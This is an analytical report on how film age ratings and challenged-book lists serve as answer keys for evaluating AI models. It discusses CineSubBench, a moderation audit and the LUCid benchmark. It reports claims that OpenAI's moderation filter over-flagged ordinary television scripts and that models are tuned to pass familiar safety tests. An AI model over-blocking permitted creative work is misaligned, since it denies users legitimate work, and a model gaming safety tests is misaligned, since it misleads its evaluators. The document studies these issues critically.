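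National averages also hide disagreement within a country. John Fithian, who then led the American cinema owners' association, told the MPAA that people on the coasts care more about violence and less about sex and nudity, and that the reverse is true in the middle of the country. CARA has to give each film the same rating for both groups.

### How ratings drift

*Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom* (1984) is rated PG, although in one scene a priest pulls a beating heart out of a man's chest. Parents complained, and the association introduced PG-13 the same year. CARA's present rules don't allow a new rating to replace the old one for a version that has already been released, so old ratings stay in the database even when standards change. An auditor who samples PG films from several decades is therefore using labels assigned under different standards.

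In *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films* (2004), Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota compared American ratings with content scores from parents' review services for films released between 1992 and 2003. They found that films with the same rating contained more of the material that parents worry about over time, a change often called "ratings creep". The reviewers' own standards could also have changed over those years, but if they became more lenient, their scores would have hidden some of the creep.

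Later research has focused on violence. In *Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (2013), Brad Bushman and colleagues found that gun violence in top-selling PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985. Dan Romer, one of those colleagues, argued in 2014 that violent films that would once have been rated R were now rated PG-13.

This drift is not necessarily a mistake, because CARA is supposed to follow parents' views as they change. It tells its appeals board to disregard comparisons with older films if those views have changed since. But this justifies the drift only if parents have become more tolerant of violence, and years of PG-13 action films may themselves have changed what parents consider normal.

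British rating standards have become more lenient about some content and stricter about other content. The BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* (2024) announced guidelines that are more lenient about cannabis misuse at 12A, provided it is not detailed, glamorised or frequent. The guidelines are stricter about sex scenes, and some that would have passed at 12A under the 2019 guidelines are now more likely to get a 15. An earlier revision, described by the European Audiovisual Observatory, responded to calls for stricter treatment of language at U and more flexibility about very strong language at 15. So a model that disagrees with a 2022 rating might be applying the 2024 guidelines correctly. An auditor could find these cases by recording the date of each rating and the guidelines then in force.

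France changed its rules as well as its thresholds. Until a 2017 reform, unsimulated sex automatically led to a ban for under-18s. A report published by Vie publique, the French government's information site, quotes the complaint that this rule left no room to consider a work's effect on its audience.

### Are same-sex scenes rated more strictly?

The best-known accusation that the American ratings board is biased comes from *This Film Is Not Yet Rated*, a 2006 documentary by Kirby Dick. It shows gay and lesbian sex scenes from films rated NC-17 alongside similar heterosexual scenes from films rated R. Because Dick chose the examples, they cannot show how often the board treats similar scenes differently.

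CARA denies the charge. The MPAA says that a film gets an R or NC-17 because of how graphic a scene is, and never gets more than a PG-13 for its theme alone. But if theme can raise a rating as far as PG-13, a film with a gay couple and nothing explicit could in principle get a PG or PG-13 where the same story about a man and a woman would get a G.

Because CARA aims to match parents' views, raters who did their job faithfully would reproduce any prejudice most parents held, such as objecting more to a kiss between two men than to one between a man and a woman. The lists of content in the 2018 and 2022 surveys do not separate same-sex scenes from others, so they cannot show whether parents judge them differently.

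A convincing test of whether boards rate same-sex scenes more strictly would take a large random sample of scenes, match them for explicitness, length and context, and compare the ratings. Without such a test, an auditor can still check a particular answer key by seeing whether a model's supposed errors are concentrated in films with same-sex couples. If the model rates those films more leniently than the board did, someone needs to watch them before counting the answers as mistakes.

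### One questionnaire, many ratings

Digital shops receive far more games and apps than any board could examine in advance. The International Age Rating Coalition, a group of rating authorities from several parts of the world, therefore has developers fill in a single questionnaire about violence, sex, language, gambling and features such as contact with other users. Software then applies each authority's rules to the same answers and produces a rating for each region, such as ESRB for North America and PEGI for most of Europe. A simulated casino game, for example, can be rated Teen in the United States and 18 in Europe.

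These ratings are unusually useful to an auditor for comparing regional rules, because every region rates the game from the same description. They are less useful for checking whether a label is correct. If the developer forgets to mention a violent scene, every region's rating may be too low, and five labels could match but all be wrong for the same reason. The authorities can check and correct ratings after release, but nobody has to play the game before it gets its first label.

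Film ratings are starting to work in a similar way. BBFC (2025) announced a pilot of CLEARD, an AI system that uses data from one expert's viewing of a film or programme to generate age ratings for several countries. The board intends these ratings for streaming services and says CLEARD will offer them only where any necessary local approval is in place. Researchers comparing ratings across countries will need to know which came from separate viewings and which from CLEARD.

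### When AI helps to make the label

The BBFC first used an AI tool in its rating work to help classify the entire HBO Max catalogue before the service launched in Britain on 26 March 2026. Every title in the library carries a BBFC rating (Roseveare, 2026, *BBFC deploys AI tool to classify HBO Max library*). The tool produced detailed notes on possible issues such as violence, nudity or bad language for compliance officers to review. The officers remained solely responsible for the final ratings and content advice. According to the BBFC, the work took six months and would have needed about 1,570 officer working days without the tool.

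The BBFC is also developing Mira, a system that scans video and records how strong each issue is and when it occurs. A government grant of £988,856 supported a project to turn the prototype into a usable product by the end of September 2026. The BBFC expects Mira to reduce human error by spotting details that people miss, and it may well do so, for example when an officer is tired near the end of a long series.

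When an AI tool helps to set ratings, auditors who use those ratings to score another model are partly comparing one machine's output with another's. The same can happen when schools use AI to decide which books to remove. Suppose that officers watching 100 programmes in full would rate all of them 15. An AI tool misses the decisive scene in ten, and officers who watch only the flagged scenes rate those ten 12. A second model that misses the same scenes would also rate them 12 and score 100%. A better model that noticed every scene would score 90%, because its correct ratings for those ten would be marked wrong.

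This is less serious if the officers watch whole programmes and use the notes as a reminder, because they can then catch most of what the tool misses. If they mainly check what it has flagged, they will correct its false alarms much more often than its omissions. The BBFC's announcement gives neither the tool's error rate nor the share of its suggestions that officers changed. A suggestion can also influence people who are free to reject it, so human review does not make the final label fully independent of the tool.

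An auditor could avoid the problem by using ratings from before the board adopted the tool, but those ratings have been online longer, so a model is more likely to have memorised them. A better check is to have trained people rate a sample of the newer titles in full without seeing the tool's notes. The sample should include many titles for which the tool flagged nothing, because a shared blind spot would be hardest to notice there.

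## Scoring models against age ratings

CineSubBench, published by Nayeem and colleagues in September 2026, tested how well nine language models could predict ten countries' film ratings from subtitles alone. For each film, a model received the full subtitles, which averaged about 43,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in English, but no title, year or cast list. It had to predict all ten national ratings and Common Sense Media's recommended minimum age in one reply.

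The prompt listed each country's labels, such as U, PG, 12, 15 and 18 for Britain, but left out the boards' guidelines, so a model had to know already what separates a British 12 from a 15. A model that got a rating wrong may have misjudged the film or may not have known the country's rules, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, matching 77.9% of the ratings. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched 65.4%, and Llama 4 Scout came last with 34.1%. These scores are averages over the English, Arabic, Indonesian, Persian, Romanian and Vietnamese subtitles.

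The benchmark contains 1,012 films, but the scores seem to come from only about 200 of them. The age scores for English subtitles are all multiples of 0.5%, as they would be with 200 films, and dramas make up 50.0% of the tested films but 52.5% of the whole collection. With 200 films, a score near 50% for one country has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

### The majority baseline

The majority baseline is the score for always giving the most common label. In France, 72.0% of the tested films are rated "Tous publics" (open to everyone), so a program could score 72.0% by always giving that label, without reading the subtitles. The nine models averaged 31.6%. Eight scored below the baseline, and Gemini 3.8 Flash beat it by 1.8 points, which is three or four films in 200.

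| Country | Most common rating | Majority baseline (%) | Average of nine models (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (%) | Share of errors that were too strict (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | R | 49.0 | 71.8 | 87.1 | 90.8 | 39.0 |
| United Kingdom | 15 | 47.0 | 64.9 | 77.0 | 89.2 | 56.5 |
| Australia | M | 42.5 | 64.7 | 75.6 | 89.1 | 65.2 |
| South Korea | 15 | 36.0 | 59.4 | 70.8 | 77.0 | 46.2 |
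| Sweden | 15 | 40.0 | 58.5 | 66.6 | 70.6 | 64.0 |
| Germany | 12 | 45.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 | 81.4 | 85.7 |
| Netherlands | 12 | 42.5 | 50.6 | 55.4 | 74.0 | 70.4 |
| Brazil | 14 | 31.0 | 47.4 | 56.1 | 68.6 | 21.2 |
| Singapore | M18 | 26.0 | 45.4 | 60.2 | 64.4 | 55.4 |
| France | Tous publics | 72.0 | 31.6 | 50.9 | 73.8 | 95.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 50.9% in France and 56.1% in Brazil. Always guessing the most common rating would score 72.0% in France but only 31.0% in Brazil, where ratings are spread more evenly. Sol is therefore 21.1 points below this baseline in France and 25.1 points above it in Brazil.

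The baseline averages 43.2% across the ten countries. GPT-5 Nano scored 43.9% overall, about the same as a list of ten fixed answers, and Llama 4 Scout did worse. Chance-corrected agreement measures make a similar adjustment more formally.

A model can score below the baseline even when its answers contain a lot of information about the films. A model that put the French films in exactly the right order but rated each one a step too high would score close to zero on exact matches, yet anyone who noticed the pattern could correct almost all of its answers by moving them down a step. A rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree, would distinguish this model from one that guesses badly, while a count of exact matches can't.

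Of the models' errors on French ratings, 95.3% were too strict. This is partly because "Tous publics" is the most lenient French rating, so any mistake on a film with that rating has to be too strict. Given how often the models were wrong, at least 59% of their errors would have been too strict whatever their tendencies, but this doesn't explain the full 95.3%.

The prompt may have contributed to the overly strict ratings, because it included an instruction to "be conservative" when a judgement depended on pictures the models couldn't see. But the models got the same prompt for Brazil, where only 21.2% of the errors were too strict. General caution would have made them too strict in both countries.

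A more likely explanation is that the models adjust too little from one country to the next. The French and American baselines imply that at least 21% of the tested films are rated R in the United States and open to all ages in France. *The Master*, a 2012 drama, is one of them in the benchmark's labels. From the English subtitles, Sol rated it NC-17 for the United States and 16 for France. A model that applied much the same standard everywhere would be too strict for lenient boards and too lenient for strict ones. Nayeem and colleagues did not test this explanation, but an auditor could test it by adding each board's guidelines to the prompt and checking whether the errors shrink.

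### Similar accuracy, opposite errors

Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were about equally good at predicting the ages that Common Sense Media recommends. Sol was off by 0.98 years on average and Gemini by 0.93, and each was within a year of the recommended age about 80% of the time. Always answering 14 would be off by 2.6 years on average in the full collection, so both models got useful information from the dialogue.

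But their mistakes mostly went in opposite directions. Sol gave too high an age for 48.3% of films and too low an age for 20.6%, while Gemini was too high for 15.2% and too low for 50.6%. If a streaming service used these predictions to decide what each child could see, Sol would hide nearly half the films from some children whom Common Sense Media considers old enough, and Gemini would show about half to some children whom Common Sense Media considers too young. Most of these errors are only a year, but they matter to a parent who wants a cautious filter, and the average error doesn't show their direction.

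Models from the same company may err in the same direction, though two models per company is weak evidence. GPT-5 Nano, also from OpenAI, usually gave ratings that were too high, while Google's smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite usually gave ratings that were too low.

Gemini's answers may be more permissive than Sol's only because Gemini is worse at predicting Common Sense Media's ratings. The prompt asked for that prediction, not for the model's own advice. To compare the models' values, an auditor could ask both whether a particular 12-year-old should see a film, and check whether Gemini is still more permissive.

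### What "cultural" can mean here

Nayeem and colleagues call the rating tasks "cultural prediction" and conclude that understanding a story well does not guarantee good cultural calibration. The tasks measure how well a model predicts the decisions of ten national rating systems. A French rating, for example, is a minister's decision, which may differ from what French parents think.

The boards also had more evidence than the models, because they watched the films while the models read only the dialogue. A wordless knife fight, for example, does not appear in the subtitles. This handicap varies by country. Scandinavian ratings track violence closely, whereas American ratings give unusual weight to swearing, so subtitles contain more of what matters to an American rater than to a Swedish one. This could explain why the models' average is higher for the United States than for Sweden, but so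 could the large amount of English text about American ratings.

Accuracy on American ratings fell by between 2.1 and 7.0 points with all five translated versions of the subtitles, while accuracy on French ratings stayed between 29.9% and 32.5% in every language. If translators soften swearing, the American predictions would suffer most. But the models don't seem to need to find every swear word. GPT-5 Nano matched 72.0% of the American ratings, even though it found only about 35% of the lines with strong profanity in a separate task.

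CineSubBench has no comparison with trained human classifiers who read only the subtitles, so we can't tell how much of each country's error comes from the missing pictures. If those classifiers matched 60% of the Swedish ratings, a model that matched 58.5% would be close to the practical limit.

The choice of countries and films further narrows the meaning of "cultural". The researchers looked for a combination of countries that would keep as many films as possible, and settled on five in western Europe plus Australia, Brazil, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Films needed a rating from all ten, which excludes those released in only a few countries and any that one of the boards refused to rate, so some of the sharpest disagreements may be missing. The original inventory also came from an American review site, Kids-in-Mind.

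None of the five translated languages is the main language of any of the ten countries, so the benchmark can't show whether French subtitles help a model predict French ratings.

The researchers took the ratings from IMDb, a film database, rather than directly from the boards. They converted old labels into current ones, for example by changing South Korea's older adult ratings to 19. This makes scoring possible, but it doesn't correct for changes in rating standards over time, and the films go back to 1977.

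A model may also recognise the film, and hiding the title does little to prevent this if the dialogue is full of famous names. In a small probe, several models described films about as well from the title and year alone as from the full subtitles. The probe did not test ratings, so nobody knows how much of the 77.9% is list recall, where the model remembers the official rating instead of judging the film. Testing for list recall requires separate methods.

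The limitations appendix lists three problems: models may know the films, subtitles vary between releases, and the collection does not represent world cinema. It leaves pictures, music and gestures to other, complementary evaluations. Leaving them out is reasonable when comparing models, because they all read the same text. It is harder to justify when comparing countries, because the missing pictures probably matter more to some ratings boards than to others.

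Given only subtitles, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the American, British and Australian ratings about 90% of the time. Always giving the same rating would be right less than half the time in each country. A distributor could use Gemini to estimate a film's rating before submitting it, provided that the model does as well on films not covered in its training data.

### When a text filter disagrees with a television rating

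In an older study, *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) used age ratings to judge OpenAI's moderation endpoint. This separate system scores text for categories such as violence, sexual content and harassment and flags anything above a threshold. In the version of ChatGPT they studied in 2023, a user's text could disappear behind a red notice if it broke the content policy.

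The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from synopses of first-season episodes of 100 popular American television series. They also collected 81 real scripts, one per series. The endpoint flagged 18.6% of the GPT-3.5 scripts, 17.2% of the GPT-4 scripts and 69.1% of the real ones. Among the real scripts, it flagged 50% of those rated TV-PG, which warns that a programme may not suit younger children, and 71% of those rated TV-14. Violence was the main reason scripts were flagged.

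Mahomed and colleagues concluded that OpenAI was moderating too much. Millions of people had seen these programmes on television, many were rated as suitable for teenagers, and OpenAI required users to be at least 13. They argued that if society accepts a story on television, a writing tool that blocks it is censoring legitimate culture.

The argument has some force for a screenwriter, who loses work when a filter removes the text, whatever the filter was for. But viewers use a television rating to learn what to expect from a finished programme, while the company uses its filter to catch certain kinds of text, often without knowing who wrote them or why. "I'm going to kill you" may be harmless in a detective series and alarming in a message to an ex-partner. A filter that flags both may be too blunt, but the series' rating doesn't show that the filter has failed at its intended task.

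The ratings also support the argument less well than the researchers suggest. TV-14 means a programme is unsuitable for children under 14, so flagging a TV-14 script for a 13-year-old user would agree with the rating. The TV-PG result is better evidence of excessive caution, but it comes from only a small group of scripts, because the 81 scripts were divided among three ratings.

Length complicates the comparison between real and generated scripts. The real ones averaged 11,728 words, while the generated ones averaged 576 in the pilot test used to choose the prompt. If a filter checked scripts in 576-word stretches, and each stretch had the same independent chance of being flagged, a chance of just under 6% per stretch would be enough to flag 69% of the real scripts. This is only an illustration, because the endpoint scored whole texts, but it shows how scripts twenty times as long could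 be flagged far more often without containing stronger material. Cutting the real scripts into short scenes would have made the test fairer.

The endpoint flagged generated scripts more often when the original episode had a higher age rating. But in a statistical model that included both rating and genre, the crime genre raised the chance of a flag by about 17 percentage points, while a one-unit rise in the age rating raised it by about 4. The endpoint was responding largely to subject matter that the ratings only partly capture.

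These figures are out of date because OpenAI replaced the endpoint's model within weeks of the audit. The researchers could no longer run the old version, and their early tests of the new one showed major changes.

Later work therefore turned to continuous monitoring. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduced AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly tests OpenAI's endpoint, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues. The system could detect changes in company policy, even unannounced ones. Refusals differed between companies and models. These results suggest that any figure like the 69% should carry a date and the version of the filter, though the study can't update that figure because it doesn't use television ratings.

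### Counting an R-rated recommendation as a failure

A film rating can also limit what an assistant recommends. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether assistants can use facts about a person from earlier, apparently unrelated conversations. For instance, if someone who once mentioned other pupils "in my grade" later asks for a film recommendation, a good assistant should realise that it may be talking to a teenager.

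Only 75 of the benchmark's 1,936 requests are about films. The researchers had Qwen-3.5-27B, one of the four assistants they tested, judge all the answers, including its own. They told it to consider each recommended film separately, to prefer films rated G, PG or PG-13, and to fail any answer that recommended an R-rated film without explaining why it was acceptable for teenagers. An answer could also fail if a film's subject was too intense or mature.

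Each assistant answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, with the earlier conversation that hinted at the user's age, and with a direct statement that the user was a teenager.

| Assistant | No information (% passed) | Earlier conversation (% passed) | Told the user is a teenager (% passed) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.7 | 49.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17.3 | 21.3 | 44.0 |
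| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 | 60.0 | 29.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 14.7 | 37.3 | 22.7 |

By contrast, the same assistants passed between 90.7% and 100% of the time on requests about alcohol or explicit content when they knew the user was a teenager. Okite and colleagues take this as a sign that developers have trained models to handle familiar safety tests, and that the models lack a general sense of what suits a teenager.

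That may be right, but the film rule is also much harder to satisfy than the alcohol rule, which a model can usually pass by refusing. A single R-rated film makes the whole list fail. If each film an assistant recommended had an 85% chance of being acceptable, a list of five would pass only 44% of the time, the same as GPT-5.4-mini's score.

The results for Claude and Qwen are harder to explain, because both models did much better when they had to infer the user's age from an earlier conversation than when the researchers stated it. Claude passed 45 of the 75 requests in the first case and 22 in the second. Perhaps a conversation about school is a stronger cue that the viewer is young than the word "teen" is. The gap makes it difficult to treat the scores as a simple measure of the weight each model gives to protecting teenagers.

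The rule also treats an R rating as stricter than it is. In American cinemas, viewers under 17 can see an R-rated film with a parent or guardian, so the family decides. Under the benchmark's rule, an assistant that recommended the original version of *The King's Speech* to a 15-year-old would fail unless it justified the choice, although British 12-year-olds could see the same film. The exception for justified recommendations is sensible because it lets the assistant explain why the swearing is no great concern. But an ordinary list of suggestions seldom defends each title, and the assistant isn't told that its score depends on doing so.

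The judge also needs each film's rating, and the researchers describe no step in which it looked the ratings up. If it had a rating wrong, it could fail a good answer or pass a bad one. Human reviewers agreed well with the judge on 100 sampled answers, and three different judge models agreed on 96.0% of the benchmark. But those checks covered every kind of request, and films make up only about 4% of the total, so a proportional sample of 100 would have included about four film answers. Looking up each recommended film in the American board's database would take little effort and would remove this source of error.

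The rule only sets an upper limit, so an assistant that offered a 17-year-old nothing but cartoons for small children could pass every time. The low scores are still informative. Without any information about the user, the four assistants passed at most 18.7% of the time, so a teenager who asks for a film without giving an age will often get at least one suggestion that the judge considers unsuitable.

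### Meta and the PG-13 label

In October 2025, Meta announced a PG-13 limit on AI replies to teenagers, which also covered its AI characters. The limit was part of a wider change that made PG-13 the guide to what teenagers saw by default on Instagram. Parents already knew the label, so the new settings were quick to explain.

The Motion Picture Association welcomed efforts to protect children but objected that Meta's settings had no connection with its ratings. Later that month it sent a letter demanding that Meta stop using the comparison, as the Wall Street Journal reported in November. Meta replied that it had never claimed the association's certification. On 31 March 2026 the association announced that Meta had agreed to limits on how it refers to PG-13 for Instagram's teen accounts.

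Some of the association's objections concern who may use the name PG-13, so they would apply even if Meta's filters were excellent. The association owns PG-13 as a certification mark, a trademark showing that something has met the owner's standard. It feared that parents would think it had approved Instagram's settings and would trust film ratings less whenever Meta's filters made a mistake.

The association also argued that Meta could not truthfully describe its settings as guided by PG-13, because it relied heavily on automated systems instead of a panel of parents. This difference matters to an auditor whether or not Meta uses the name. Automated systems could in principle reach the same verdicts as a panel, and Gemini's 90.8% match with American film ratings suggests this is possible, but someone would have to check that they do so for posts and chatbot replies.

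Checking a chatbot against a film rating would be difficult because chat has no obvious unit equivalent to a film. The American board's usual limit of one F-word in a PG-13 film might mean one use per reply, per conversation or per month. A teenager who talks to an AI character every evening could hear the word thirty times in a month without any conversation exceeding the film limit.

Using age ratings this way also creates a construct mismatch, meaning the label records something other than what the evaluation claims to measure. A PG-13 rating describes how strong a film's content is and was never meant to judge advice given to a particular child. Most parents would accept a scene in a PG-13 comedy where a character lives on lettuce for a week to fit into a dress. If an AI character recommended the same diet to a 14-year-old who had just said she hated her body, the reply could harm her,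 even though its words might be acceptable in a PG-13 film.

The March 2026 agreement on how Meta may refer to the rating could not establish whether Meta's AI is suitable for teenagers. To find that out, someone would have to show parents a sample of complete conversations, including the teenager's side, and ask whether they would be comfortable with their own child having them.

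## What lists of challenged and banned books record

A book can end up on the American lists of challenged and banned books without anyone involved having read it, whereas a film board watches a film before rating it. Whether a book is listed depends largely on who objects to it and who reports the objection.

### How a title reaches the library association's lists

The American Library Association's *Censorship by the Numbers* (2026) explains how the association records challenges. A title can pass through five steps:

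1. A person or group challenges a book. Merely saying that the book is bad does not count.
2. A library worker or administrator reports the attempt to the association, usually in confidence, or a news outlet covers it.
3. The association's Office for Intellectual Freedom records the challenge, whatever the library decides.
4. Each April the office publishes the previous year's most challenged titles. This is normally a top ten, but a four-way tie for eighth place made it a top eleven for 2025.
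5. The office also compiles a top 100 for each decade, which for 2010–2019 gives ranks but no counts.

Most of the reports are confidential, so an auditor usually can't check them. However, the association shares some data with researchers and has a portal where anyone can look up a title.

The association recorded 8,596 challenges to its 4,235 titles in 2025, or about two per title, according to *The Book Report 2025* (2026). The most challenged book was *Sold*, Patricia McCormick's novel about a girl sold into sexual slavery in India, with 36 challenges (The Educator's Room, 2026). So a typical entry is based on one or two challenges, and even the top entry on only a few dozen, in a country with more than 10,000 school districts.

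The association also reports that libraries banned 5,668 books in 2025, "66% of the total challenged". This figure is higher than the number of titles, so it must include a title again each time a library removes it. The 66% is therefore a share of challenges, and the share of titles that at least one library removed could be higher or lower.

The American Library Association's *Top 100 Most Frequently Challenged Books* estimates that 82% to 97% of challenges go unreported to the association. The true number of challenges would then be about 5.6 to 33 times the recorded number. The association made the estimate by comparing its database with several independent studies that had used freedom-of-information requests to find challenges. The estimate accompanies the 2010–2019 list and may not fit today's large campaigns, which probably attract more press coverage.

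### How PEN America counts

PEN America collects cases that people report to it directly or that the media cover. It counts any removal, however short, and any other reduction in pupils' access that results from an objection or a law. Its spreadsheet for 2021–22 has one row for each title in each district and gives the type of ban, its date and who started it. A title removed from fifty schools in a large district therefore takes one row, as does a title removed from the only school in a small one.

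PEN America's *Banned in the USA* divides the bans of 2023–24 into three types. Schools removed 43% of the books completely, removed 44% while reviewing them, and restricted 13%, for instance by requiring a parent's permission. In 2021–22 complete removals were only 13% of the total, so "banned" in the index now refers to a more severe restriction on average.

The two organisations' latest counts differ in almost every respect:

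| | American Library Association | PEN America |
|---|---|---|
| Places covered | Public, school and university libraries | Public schools |
| Latest period | Calendar year 2025 | School year 2025–26 |
| What puts a title in the count | An attempt to remove or restrict it, even if the attempt fails | A removal or restriction, even a short one |
| Removal during a review | Not a ban | A ban |
| Titles | 4,235 | 7,370 |
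| Cases | 8,596 challenges, including 5,668 bans | 11,982 bans |

*Sold* came first in both lists, with 25 removals in PEN America's count. Further down, the lists can easily differ. An auditor who wants books people have objected to should use the association's data. For books pupils have lost access to, the auditor should start with PEN America's data and filter it by type of ban.

### What gets a book listed besides its content

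Organised campaigns now supply most of the entries, so the number of titles challenged depends heavily on how long the campaigners' lists are. In 2025, 94% of the titles challenged were challenged along with other books, by people who submitted lists that often included books they hadn't read. Only 487 of the association's recorded incidents targeted books, an average of about 18 challenges each. Total incidents fell from 821 in 2024 to 713 in 2025 (American Libraries, *ALA Releases State of America's Libraries 2026 Report*, 2026), yet the number of titles was five short of the record.

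One listing also makes others more likely. Books that one district bans are often banned in others, and campaigners may target several more of an author's books after one is banned, according to infoDOCKET's *New Report From PEN America* (2023). If ten districts remove the same novel, they may have copied one another, so an auditor shouldn't treat the removals as ten independent judgments that the book is objectionable.

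State law can change the lists even faster. Iowa passed a law in 2023 that limited teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity and required schools to remove books describing sex acts. Schools there pulled over 3,000 books in 2023–24, the second-highest state total, according to PEN America's *The Bills Igniting Book Bans*. Texas had 1,781 bans in 2024–25, according to School Library Journal's *PEN America Releases Latest Public Schools Book Ban Report*, and more than 8,100 in 2025–26, according to Common Dreams. The 2025–26 figure is about 68% of the latest national count, so an audit that took its listed books only from that year would mostly be using the decisions of Texas school districts.

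A few districts can also dominate the count. In 2021–22, three districts made up 47% of PEN America's national count: Central York, Pennsylvania (439 bans), North East, Texas (434), and Collierville, Tennessee (326), according to the Center of the American Experiment's *Is there really widespread book banning?*. In 2025–26, all of the bans came from 114 districts (Hershberger 2026, *School Book Bans Hit Record High Last Year*). A district with a large collection has more books to remove, and one with a local newspaper is more likely to have its removals noticed. Reporting also depends on library staff, some of whom may worry about their jobs.

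The most frequently challenged books tend to be famous, because a famous book is in more libraries where someone can object to it. The association's list for 2010–2019 includes *1984*, *Beloved*, *The Hunger Games* and the Bible. Most entries in PEN America's index are much more obscure. Spoon, Langrock and colleagues (2023) found that banned books are often less popular works by less famous authors. An auditor who samples from a top 100 will therefore get books that a language model's training data covers extensively, while one who samples from the full index will get many that it barely covers.

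### Authors, topics and local politics

*Book Bans in Political Context* (Goncalves, Langrock and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first broad statistical studies of American book bans. It combined the 2,532 bans that PEN America recorded for 2021–22 with county records, book sales, online activity and a new dataset on authors' demographics.

Langrock and Spoon report in *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children's Literature Featuring Diverse Characters* that authors of colour wrote 39% of the banned books, and women of colour wrote almost a quarter. By comparison, authors of colour are 10% of American authors and write less than 5% of the most popular books. When the researchers grouped the banned books by genre, 59% were either children's books with diverse characters or non-fiction about historical figures and social movements.

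The disparity is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the comparison is with authors in general. The best comparison would be with the books that the districts owned. If authors of colour had written 20% of those books, the disparity would be about twofold instead of fourfold. The researchers complain of a lack of data about publishing.

Most bans took place in Republican-majority counties. But among right-leaning counties, those that had become less conservative over the previous two decades were more likely to ban books than their neighbours. Goncalves and colleagues also found that bans had little effect on national or state interest in the books, as measured by Google searches and sales. They concluded that the bans worked less as censorship than as symbolic politics, meant to energise a shrinking group of voters.

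The county pattern is consistent with that explanation, but it doesn't show anyone's motives, and people in a changing county may also have more to disagree about. National sales are a poor test of whether a ban works as censorship, since a 12-year-old who can't find a book at school may have no money to buy it. A later study found that a ban can increase sales, especially when it attracts news coverage, according to Library Journal's *Book Bans in American Libraries*.

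The authorship finding matters most to an auditor. If a model adds more warnings to banned books than to others, it may be reacting to sexual content, to the controversy, or to books about Black or gay characters. These often occur together on the association's list. In 2025, 39% of its titles represented the experiences of LGBTQIA+ people and people of colour.

### Are the banned books really gone?

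Conservative analysts have challenged PEN America's count by checking it against school library catalogues. In *The Book Ban Mirage*, Greene, Eden and Marino (2023) looked up 1,868 entries from the 2021–22 index in districts with public online catalogues. They found that 1,378 of them (74%) were still listed as available in the same district. Of the 490 that were not, 203 were in Texas and 174 in Florida. They argue that most people understand "banned" to mean unavailable, so PEN America's figures are misleading.

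Many of these books had only been under review. Greene and colleagues found 80% of the books that PEN America had marked as "pending investigation", as we would expect if schools returned most of them after review. They also found 42% of those marked as banned in libraries or in both libraries and classrooms, which casts more doubt on the list. The published totals for the two groups add up to 2,114 books instead of 1,868, so some of these figures are wrong. Using the larger total would lower the overall share found from 74% to 65%, still a clear majority.

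A catalogue check shows whether a book was listed on the day of the search. A book that a school removed in October and returned in March would appear as available in a later search, though pupils had gone without it for months. A listed book might also be in a storeroom or open only to older pupils. PEN America warns in its spreadsheet that districts have since reversed some of the bans.

PEN America's *Banned in the USA* defends the organisation's broad definition of a ban, arguing that even a brief restriction counts because a school year passes quickly and because removing a book sends pupils a message. This is a reasonable position for an organisation that defends access to books, but it doesn't answer the complaint that many readers will take 2,532 bans to mean 2,532 permanent removals.

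The dispute is mostly about what "banned" means, and an auditor can avoid much of it by stating which kind of removal counts. If "banned" means that pupils cannot get the book, the 2021–22 index is a poor answer key, because most of its checked entries would be wrong by the time of the search. An auditor would need to check whether the same error rate holds for recent years, because complete removals had risen to 43% of the index by 2023–24. Greene and colleagues got similar results from a random sample of PEN America's next report, but that was before the largest increase.

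### Objections from left and right

*To Kill a Mockingbird*, Harper Lee's novel about a white lawyer who defends a Black man falsely accused of rape, came 15th on the association's list for 2010–2019. People have objected to it for very different reasons. In 1966 a Virginia school board voted to remove it as immoral because the plot involves rape. More recent critics, often on the left, have objected to its racial slurs and to its use of a white hero in a story about racism against Black people. The book's rank combines all such complaints, so if a model warns a parent about it, we can't tell from the listing whether the warning reflects prudishness or concern about racist language.

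*The polarization of literary censorship in the U.S.* (Szetela, Ji and Macy, 2025) reports how 832 Americans rated statements about children's books from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Conservatives averaged 1.07 and liberals −1.17 on the statement that public elementary schools should not assign a book about an inspiring transgender character. Liberals averaged 0.09 and conservatives −0.09 on the statement that publishers should discontinue a children's book accused of racism, sexism or homophobia.

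Szetela and colleagues conclude that liberals and conservatives both support censoring some children's books, though different ones. The evidence is weaker for liberals, whose average of 0.09 is too close to zero to count as support. Both groups opposed letting a public library remove a book because it might upset some parents. The people who challenge books are evidently not a good sample of liberals or conservatives in general.

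Library lists may also miss some objections from the left, because progressive critics have often pressured publishers. Szetela and colleagues describe publishers cancelling books they had agreed to publish and withdrawing others. Libraries don't receive challenges to books that were never published.

### Why absence from a list proves little

More than 4,500 of the 7,370 titles in PEN America's latest count were listed for the first time. An auditor using earlier years' lists to choose "uncontroversial" books could have picked any of these new titles. This is a problem for studies that use unlisted books as a control group, as the 2026 restricted-books study did.

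Under-reporting also weakens a book's absence from the list as evidence that nobody challenged it. Suppose three towns each receive a challenge to the same novel, and each challenge has an 18% chance of reaching the association, the optimistic end of its own estimate. The chance that the association hears of none of them is 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82, or about 55%. At the pessimistic end, where only 3% of challenges are reported, the chance is about 91%. Challenges to famous books are probably reported more often, so absence is better evidence that a bestseller held by most school libraries for decades went unchallenged than that a little-known novel did.

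A book such as an explicit novel can also be missing from the list because schools found it too controversial to buy, so there was no copy to challenge. An unlisted book may therefore be harmless, obscure, recently published or absent from libraries, and an auditor has to find out which.

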